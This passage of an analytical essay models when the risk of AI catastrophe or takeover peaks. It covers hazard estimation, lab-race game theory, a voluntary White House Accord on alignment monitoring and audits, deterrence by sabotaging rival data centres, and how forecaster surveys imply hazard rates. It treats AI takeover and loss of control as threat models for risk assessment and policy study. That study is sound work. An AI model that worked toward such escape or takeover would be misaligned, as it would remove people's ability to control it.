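Regulators can count chips and check how companies use them, but to set a ceiling or a budget on risk, they need a numerical estimate of the hazard itself. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Advanced AI has no such history, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

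Waiting for data would not help much either. Suppose assessors put a company's hazard at 1 percent a month when it is really 3 percent. The chance of getting through a year without a takeover is 89 percent if they are right and 70 percent if they are wrong. A safe year would therefore be only weak evidence that they were right, and only a takeover would prove them wrong.

The AI Futures Project proposes a weighted average of estimates from several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee. It concedes that companies would pressure the assessors, and that the assessments companies now allow do not produce the numbers this proposal needs. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests giving this work to AI systems that can read a lab's code and research notes. These systems would estimate the chance of specific disasters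 over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Forecasts at several horizons would at least show whether the forecasters expect the hazard to rise, though nobody could check the forecasts of rare disasters in time.

Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover has happened. The AI Futures Project mentions early signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. Using a late sign would make the hazard appear to peak later, possibly well after governments had lost the power to act.

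Some critics think these problems rule out the approach for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes on the AI Futures Project's own blog that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. In Westover's view, assessors would fall back on unprincipled judgments, and companies would carry on with official approval. Westover also compares a plan to stop dangerous models just before deployment to braking near a cliff edge with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. This objection is serious if the hazard rises as steeply as in Gan's scenario. There it grows more than tenfold from month 15 to month 18, so an assessment could be badly out of date within weeks.

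### What happens after month 18

The inputs to Gan's model are the AI Futures Project's judgments, as Gan acknowledges. Some conclusions hold even if these inputs change a lot. If the full-speed risk is 10 percent instead of 75, the curve shrinks in proportion and peaks at about 0.09 a month. If the ceiling on monthly risk is lowered by the same proportion, learn-then-replay still needs the same productivity from safety research, relative to the fitted value. The length of the takeoff period matters more. Gan cites forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months, but they also give a 10 percent chance that takeoff lasts more than 3.6 years, or more than 15.5 years in the slowest forecast. With a 36-month takeoff period, learn-then-replay gives up 43 percent of five-year services instead of 13.

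A less obvious assumption of the basic scenario is that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The hazard falls from 1.20 a month just before the end to zero just after, on the theory that people who still control such a capable AI could use it to keep its successors safe. But half of that 1.20 is state risk from a model that would still exist the next day. If that state risk continued, with ordinary safety research reducing it by 8.3 percent a month, it would add about 7 to the cumulative hazard and make a takeover practically certain.

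Gan tries a version with this continuing danger, scaling down all the hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent. About five sixths of the danger then comes after the takeoff period. The ceiling that the lab meets by slowing down late now lowers the risk by 52 percentage points instead of 10, because what the lab learns during the slowdown keeps protecting people afterwards. The case for slowing down late is therefore much stronger if the danger outlasts the takeoff.

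## Races between developers and between states

Most of the plans in Gan's simulations depend on a lab being able to wait. A lab with close rivals may be unable to wait, and if its rivals are in the same position, all of them may go faster than any of them would like. Competition can therefore make the worst part of a transition more dangerous without changing who comes out ahead.

### Cutting corners to stay in front

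*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

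Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 1. The second team gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will accept almost any danger to win. To overtake, it needs a safety level 0.3 below the leader's. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so closer races are more dangerous. Currie (2026), in the draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, also finds that a large lead makes a race safer.

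The table shows the chance of disaster, from the paper's formulas, when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk because a team faces the danger from cutting corners on safety only if it wins. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by lowering safety. When capabilities are public, extra teams also tend to narrow the gap between the top two.

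Knowing how close rivals are raises the risk, because a team with a close rival can see that cutting corners on safety could decide the race. Without that knowledge, a team that cut corners would often give up safety for no benefit, because it would have won or lost anyway.

Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. When capability ranges from 0 to 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. A race can also be safer when teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own, if enmity is low and capability matters little.

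In this model, danger arises only when the winner switches on its AI. The model shows how a race can make that step riskier, but not how the risk changes over the months before it.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three rival labs into the takeoff model described earlier. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, and one wins a commercial prize on top of its ordinary business. When the labs race, they put 50 percent into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and run a risk of about 6 percent. The average monthly hazard would fall from 7.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

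The common rule allows only 0.06 percent of compute for research, and the labs make progress only because their compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. If foreign competition limited the delay to a year, the best common rule would take 30 months and leave a risk of 47 percent.

Gan attributes the difference between the race and the common rule to two forces. One is the contest for the prize. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, and a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. The labs as a group gain nothing from this, because one of them gets the prize at any speed. The other force is the hazard externality, the risk that each lab imposes on others. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the business of all three, but a lab that is deciding whether to speed up counts only its own loss, a third of the total.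 (Neither the racing labs nor the common rule count losses to anyone outside the industry.)

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the gain in safety makes up for what the lab loses by waiting. The three labs together lose 0.25 percent a month, because delay only postpones their income, so a 0.25 percent improvement in the chance of survival is enough. A racing lab also loses 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning, for a total of 2.75 percent. Since it counts only a third of the benefit of safety, it needs an improvement three times as large as its loss, or about 8.3 percent.

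| Forces at work | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (the race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest from the race eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of avoidable risk if it is removed first, but only 27 if the externality is already gone. The two forces multiply each other, so the share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on the order in which they are removed. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the avoidable risk to the contest.

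The speed of the race is an input to this calculation. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth to an AI lab, so Gan chooses the value that makes racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and the calculation assigns the rest to the contest by construction. The contest's large share is therefore not independent evidence that labs are racing for a prize.

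The common rule's 69 months and 6 percent risk do not depend on the fitted value of a head start, but they do depend on the rest of the takeoff model. If Gan assumes that racing labs put only 25 percent of compute into research, the risk from racing falls to 66 percent and the common rule's risk stays at 6 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule leaves a risk of about 4 percent, and the contest's average share of the avoidable risk drops to 44 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality alone would push research above 50 percent of compute, which would explain the race without a contest. The fit also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. The direction of the result is more robust, because racing labs go faster than they would under the common rule for any positive value of a head start, as long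 as an extra month of delay adds more safety when research is fast than when it is slow.

More labs make the race worse in this model too. Two labs would take 28 months with a 53 percent risk, and four would take less than 15 months with an 81 percent risk, even though Gan holds the total danger at any given speed constant. But each new lab brings its own compute, so this differs from breaking up an existing industry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines that case and finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, plausibly because a firm that drops out still faces the danger from those that continue. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more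 or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

Gan's race would end if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and any lab that sped up the shared research would bring forward its own danger as much as everyone else's, so the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team learns only how far its rivals have come and can't use what they have built. Real publication would fall well short of Gan's ideal, because labs could delay it or keep some research private. Publication would also help foreign rivals.

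### When danger stops a race

The labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep it, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. A catastrophe that would end both firms' profits can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

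Suppose racing adds 20 percent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 10 percent a year from its rival's, and the threshold rises at half the racing speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 5 percent. For a hazard that is constant above the threshold, there are three cases:

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do, starting level at the threshold |
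|---|---|
| Less than 5% a year | They race, because the extra growth is worth the danger |
| 5 to 10% a year | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| More than 10% a year | They can pace, and endless racing is no longer stable |

In the middle case, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gets only a short period of safety in return. Each can instead promise to pace as long as the other does and to race forever after any breach. Above 10 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

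A more dangerous technology can therefore lead to a safer path. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, the firms race, and the chance of disaster over twenty years is 55 percent. At 12 percent, they can stay at the threshold and face no risk, but only if they know the hazard. Firms that believed it was 4 percent when it was 12 would race and face a 91 percent chance of disaster over the same period.

Restraint also has to start early enough. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms would have to pause development for a long time, losing growth while the hazard continued, so they keep racing even in the high-risk case. Of two industries with the same technology and the same rate of safety progress, one could show restraint while the other kept racing because its capability started too far above the threshold.

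In this model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms can safely advance faster. If the threshold rose at three quarters of the racing speed, the limits in the table would fall to 2.5 and 5 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, racing labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up. If safety research is 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the labs' old speed, but they raise their research share to 61 percent of compute, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

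Secrecy weakens restraint, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh represent secrecy as a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing survives a delay of up to a little over two years if the hazard is 6 percent, and up to about eight years if it is 8 percent. Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is below 5 percent, and survives any delay if it is above 10 percent.

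Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about knowledge from Armstrong and colleagues because the two models differ in timing. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly, and each needs to see what the other is doing in order to punish cheating. AI companies do observe each other and react over time, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, at least until one company thinks that a single final push will settle the race.

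### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower frontier development, and other heads of American AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, soon voiced support. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

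Each signatory commits itself to four layers of controls:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.
- An internal team that checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A board-level committee, also independent, that reviews the findings.

The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility of making the four steps law. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement.

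Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each lab still gains as much from going faster. In Gan's model, if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute but kept racing, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on research would lower it to 4 percent. The racing labs leave no compute for customers because the model gives them no income from customers during the takeoff. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less.

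A voluntary promise to go slower would not do much better unless every lab kept it. If only one lab cut its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its two rivals would slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would be 57 percent. The risk would fall by only about a quarter as much as it would under a rule that bound all three.

The accord could still affect speed indirectly. Audits might convince companies that the hazard is higher than they thought, or show them that their rivals are not secretly ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, either change in belief could make restraint possible. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results, so a rival may never see them. It also does not bind developers in other countries.

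### When a state expects to fall behind

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But states, unlike companies, can attack a rival before it gets too far ahead. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why a state might do this even when both sides know war is wasteful.

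Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 20 percent chance after power shifts. War costs each side 10. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50. If it waits, the rising state can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it will accept no less in a settlement. That leaves at most 30 for the declining state, so it attacks now.

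Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 55 and avoided the war, but they face a commitment problem. Even if the rising state promised these terms, it would have every reason to demand more once it was stronger. It cannot bind itself in advance, so the declining state cannot rely on the promise.

In general, let S be the value of what is in dispute, p the declining state's chance of winning now, and q its chance after the shift. The costs of war are c for the declining state and k for the rising one. Attacking now gives Sp − c. Waiting gives at most S − [S(1 − q) − k], which equals Sq + k. The declining state attacks if

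S(p − q) > c + k.

The left side is the value of the shift in power, and the right side is the total loss from war, which peace would avoid. In the example, the shift is worth 40, which is greater than the total loss of 20. If each side lost 25 in a war, as might happen between nuclear powers, the total loss would be 50 and a peaceful settlement would be possible. The calculation assumes that the shift comes too quickly for the rising state to give much compensation beforehand. If the shift took decades, the rising state could keep offering a share that matched the current balance of power, and attacking might never be better than accepting the offer.

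AI could shift the balance of power between states unusually far and fast. If one state expected its rival to have superintelligence within a year, and thought this would cut its own chance of winning any conflict from about half to almost nothing, it might think an attack worthwhile despite very heavy losses. It would have to attack before the rival finished, since afterwards it would have little to gain from fighting. The risk of war would therefore peak before the shift was complete and then fall, whichever state would have won in the end. A forecast of which country will lead in 2035 does not show this risk. Because states act on their expectations, a false report that a rival was close to superintelligence could have the same effect as a true one.

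In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose using this threat to keep the peace. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," a state that sought AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Fudenberg and Koh describe the idea as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through threats against each other's data centres. If both governments believed these threats, neither would have much reason to race.

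Under the inequality, such threats could be credible because sabotage causes much smaller losses than war. If the two sides lost a total of 5 from sabotage and it reliably prevented the shift, it would be worthwhile for any shift worth more than about 5, compared with 20 for the war in the example. The threats are also dangerous because states would have reason to act earlier and over smaller shifts, and a limited operation could still grow into a war if the victim retaliated.

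The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack, whereas a government trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to act before anyone knew whether the project would succeed. It would have to judge how close the rival was to success using incomplete intelligence, and there may be no clear line between ordinary AI development and a bid for dominance. A state that feared sabotage might hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make its progress harder to judge and give its rival a reason to strike while it still could. Sabotage might also only delay the rival, since destroying chips does not destroy what researchers have learned.

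These problems are less serious if each side can check what the other is doing and the balance of power changes slowly. A rising state's promise to share the benefits of superintelligence helps only if that state makes the promise hard to break before it becomes stronger, for example by giving its rival joint control over the data centres.

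## What forecasters have been asked, and what their answers say about timing

The danger levels in models of takeoffs and races come from the judgement of a few people. Much larger groups have estimated the danger from AI in surveys, in tournaments and on forecasting websites. These groups were asked different questions, only some of which concern the worst point, though commentators often quote the results side by side as estimates of "AI risk."

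### Where things end, and how far they fall

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Katja Grace, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. In one question, the researchers had to suppose that machines will someday outperform people at every task, then divide 100 percent among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run," from extremely good to extremely bad. The question is about the endpoint, so a researcher who expected ten terrible years followed by ten thousand excellent ones should have answered "extremely good."

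The survey also covered the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, with answers that varied far less. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Because the outcome is permanent, its worst point is also its endpoint. But the question has no deadline, so the answers don't imply any particular hazard rate.

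The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters," people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting contests. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. Of the experts, 57.5 percent expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, but neither this nor the AGI forecast rules out a disaster in 2032.

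Other questions are about a fall, such as Tamay (2018), *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. The decrease must happen within a five-year period but can have any cause. In about August 2025, the forecast from 398 people was 35 percent. A fall of that size counts even if the population reaches a new record by 2100, so this is a drawdown question, but it covers only fast drawdowns. A decline of 1.5 percent a year for twenty years would reduce the population by about a quarter, but it wouldn't count because the fall in any five-year period would be less than 10 percent.

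The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar threshold in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 forecasters worked in teams, explained their reasoning and revised their forecasts over four stages. One question was whether AI would cause more than 10 percent of humans to die within five years. World population currently grows by about 4 percent in five years, so a disaster that killed 10 percent would shrink it by only about 6 percent, and would count in the tournament but not on Metaculus.

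The tournament had a separate question about AI reducing the population below 5,000, which is extinction for practical purposes. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of the catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1 and 0.4 percent. So both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave many survivors, and an extinction estimate would not count those catastrophes. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) has a forecast of 2 percent from 76 people.

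In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about deaths on the same scale in two scenarios: one where progress is slow and AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and one where progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

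Probabilities are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

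That figure is a poor guide to how deep the worst point would be, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts may have pictured different harms, and that the figures summarize beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up.

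### From cumulative forecasts to a hazard rate

Forecasts for several dates contain some information about timing. If P is the chance of a catastrophe by a given date, then 1 − P equals e^(−H). Subtracting the cumulative hazard at one date from that at a later date, and dividing by the years between them, gives

average hazard = ln((1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)) / years between the dates.

Suppose a forecaster gives 2 percent by 2030, 10 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. The average hazard is then ln(0.98/0.90)/20, or 0.43 percent a year, between 2030 and 2050, and ln(0.90/0.88)/50, or 0.045 percent a year, between 2050 and 2100. These answers imply that the annual danger is about ten times higher before 2050 than after it, although the forecaster never mentioned a peak.

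The table applies the formula to the median forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, treating each date as the end of that year.

| Forecasters | Chance by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Hazard per year until 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35%, 5%, 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
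| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In every row, the hazard is lower after 2050 than in the two decades before, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3. These forecasts suggest a low, broad peak in the hazard. In the AI Futures Project's 75 percent scenario, the hazard averages almost 8 percent a month, about 400 times the highest value in the table. That figure is for a different event, however, an irreversible loss of control.

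Even the hump in the hazard curve depends on small differences in the answers. If the median answer for 2050 in the rapid world had been 4 percent instead of 5, the hazard after 2050 would be only a sixth lower than before it. People who round their answers to 1, 5 and 10 percent are not choosing between curves that depend on a one-point difference. The median at each date may also come from a different person, so the curve may not describe anyone's beliefs.

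The tournament offers another reason for caution. The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other participants' answers. Among the fifth of AI experts who did this best, the medians were 0.03, 0.5 and 3 percent. Their implied hazard rises after 2050 from 0.024 to 0.051 percent a year. That group had only five members, and skill at predicting other people's opinions may have little to do with skill at predicting events. Actual results don't settle whether to trust superforecasters or experts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

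For the smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the 2026 experts' answers imply that the danger falls only modestly after 2035, though their dates alone might suggest a peak in the early 2030s. If the disaster comes at all, they gave it a one in four chance of coming by 2031 and even odds of coming by 2035. Combined with the 62 percent chance by 2050, and assuming the dates refer to events before then, these answers mean a chance of about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. The chance that the disaster happens in any particular year then drops by nearly half after 2035, from 3.9 to 2.1 percentage points. But the hazard, which is the chance in a given year if the disaster has not happened yet, drops only from about 5 to 4 percent.

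For rare events the correction is small, so a date forecast roughly shows how the hazard changes over time. Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) had a median date of May 2036, with the middle half of the probability between July 2029 and December 2050. If the overall chance of catastrophe is low, the implied hazard in the early 2030s is about seven times the average for the second half of the century. This early peak is much sharper than in any row of the table, but it comes from an older snapshot of 161 forecasters.

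### Peaks that are not there, and peaks that don't show

A falling hazard in a forecast need not mean that the forecaster expects the danger to fall. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that AI is dangerous, with a constant hazard of 5 percent a year forever, and a 50 percent chance that it is perfectly safe. Neither world has a peak. Your forecast nevertheless has one at the start:

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance that the world is the dangerous one | Forecast hazard per year |
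|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 27% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.4% |

Each safe year is evidence that you live in the safe world, so the expected hazard declines, even though the dangerous world is as dangerous in year 50 as in year 1. The same effect may partly explain why deaths were concentrated early among the ovarian cancer patients described at the start, since the frailest patients tend to die first even if nobody's own risk has changed.

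The 2026 forecast for rapid progress fits this explanation closely. Someone who assigned a 13 percent probability to a world with a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, and 87 percent to a safe world, would put the probability of a catastrophe at 1.1 percent by 2030, 5.0 percent by 2050 and 10.1 percent by 2100. The median expert's answers were 1, 5 and 10 percent. The halving of the hazard after 2050 is therefore no evidence that experts expect a peak, though the match doesn't show that they reason this way.

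Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree has the same effect. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Even if each group expected a constant hazard, the average of their forecasts would show a declining one.

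Readers can also make the opposite error and miss a peak that the forecasts conceal. If forecasters were sure that one year between 2031 and 2050 would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and the others none, but had no idea which year, their forecast hazard would stay between 1 and 1.25 percent a year throughout. Yearly forecasts concealed the certain crisis in the section on first passage for the same reason. Forecasts for long periods can conceal peaks too. If all the hazard from 2031 to 2050 in the rapid world fell within eighteen months, at about 2.7 percent a year, the answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 would not change.

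Measuring time from a milestone instead of from the calendar would remove the uncertainty about dates. The tournament came closest to this in a follow-up survey that asked forecasters to assume artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, while experts gave 6 and 7 percent. Of the total risk by 2200, the experts placed about six sevenths before 2100, while the superforecasters placed two thirds after 2100, at least thirty years after the milestone. The two groups seem to disagree about when extinction would happen as well as how likely it is.

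But only 23 experts answered, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. When asked to assume instead that AI causes explosive economic growth by 2070, the experts answered 3 and 5 percent, which leaves much more of the risk for later.

The 2026 rapid scenario also comes close to fixing a milestone, because it assumes that very capable AI exists by 2030. The median expert still placed half of the risk after 2050, which suggests they didn't expect a short, sharp peak in risk around the arrival of such AI. The answer for 2030 is harder to interpret, because a catastrophe in 2028, for example, might halt AI research, and the scenario's condition of rapid progress by 2030 would then not be met. Experts who noticed this should have given a lower number for the early years than they would have given for the danger of heading towards such AI.

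Milestones don't remove the false peak, because people can be just as unsure whether AI will be dangerous after the milestone. To detect a false peak, an organizer would need a separate curve for each case, such as one where developers can reliably control their systems and one where they can't.

### Scenarios that follow a path

The scenario *AI 2027* follows AI development month by month and then splits into two endings, in one of which AI wipes out humanity. Readers of such a scenario can see which event leads to which, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and what a government could have known at the time, none of which they could learn from a set of probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

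*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, recommends using even numerical forecasts in this way. It points out that defence planners don't wait for agreement on how likely a war over Taiwan is before preparing for one. They choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. On this view, a government could prepare for a sudden loss of jobs or a major cyberattack without settling whether the chance is 5 or 20 percent.

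That is sensible advice for deciding what to prepare for, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on each danger. A scenario describes one path, and its detail makes it both more convincing and less likely. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 percent chance of coming true as written. The author also chooses how bad its lowest point is. A reader of *AI 2027* learns how a catastrophe might unfold, but not how often similar paths end in catastrophe or how bad other paths get.

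Scenarios and forecasts could be combined. Suppose a group writes three scenarios that together cover every possible outcome, and the lowest points of an employment index in them are 78, 70 and 55. If forecasters give the scenarios probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the chance that the index ever drops below 72 is 50 percent (30 plus 20). In practice, three scenarios can't cover every outcome. Adding more would give a finer picture, but each would need its own probability.

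Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a trajectory would change under a different policy, because decision-makers can't tell from a bare probability what their choices would achieve. The institute's slow and rapid worlds partly do this, but they specify only how capable AI is in 2030, not how it gets there. A forecast of the worst point would be more useful if it were conditioned on events along the way, such as a year's pause before a major release.

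### How to ask about the worst point

A usable question needs a published index, a window, and a rule for which version of the data counts. One example is "What will be the lowest monthly employment rate for Americans aged 25 to 54 between January 2027 and December 2031, as first published?" Forecasters would give a range for this minimum and the chance that it falls below a threshold such as 75 percent. The data should be monthly to capture brief drops like the one in spring 2020, when this rate fell from about 80 to about 70 percent within two months.

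The organizer should also ask for the rate in the final month. The chance that the minimum rate is below 75 percent, minus the chance that the final rate is, gives the chance that the rate falls below 75 percent but recovers by the final month. Almost no existing AI survey measures this. A negative result would show that the forecaster had answered carelessly. Two more questions would cover timing and duration by asking when the minimum occurs and how many months the rate is below 75 percent.

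The Brier score for the threshold forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the rate crossed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64 if the rate crossed the threshold and 0.04 if it didn't.

Suppose a forecaster asked about the minimum itself names 74 percent as the level it has only a 5 percent chance of falling below. The penalty is 0.05 for each point the minimum turns out above 74, and 0.95 for each point below. A minimum of 79 therefore gives a penalty of 0.25, and a minimum of 70 gives 3.8. Naming a slightly higher level lowers the penalty if the minimum is above it, but raises the penalty by nineteen times as much if the minimum is below. The expected penalty is smallest when the minimum has exactly a 5 percent chance of falling below the named level, so forecasters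 do best by stating what they believe.

One five-year window gives only one result. An organizer who asked every January about the next twelve months, for several countries and indexes, would soon have dozens, though a single global shock could decide many of them at once. Using published indexes avoids arguments about whether AI caused a particular disaster. But wars, pandemics and ordinary recessions also affect the minimum, so the organizer would still need separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress to isolate AI's share.

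None of this works for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. A good record on employment or power cuts would show that a forecaster can judge shallow, recoverable lows, but it is uncertain how far that skill extends to much deeper ones.

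## Cyberattacks and jobs as evidence from disruptions under way

Many security specialists expect AI to make software safer in the end but to help attackers first. Some economists expect a similar pattern for work, with wages falling during the transition even though the economy grows quickly. Both disruptions have already begun, so we can compare these expectations with events.

### Why attackers might gain first

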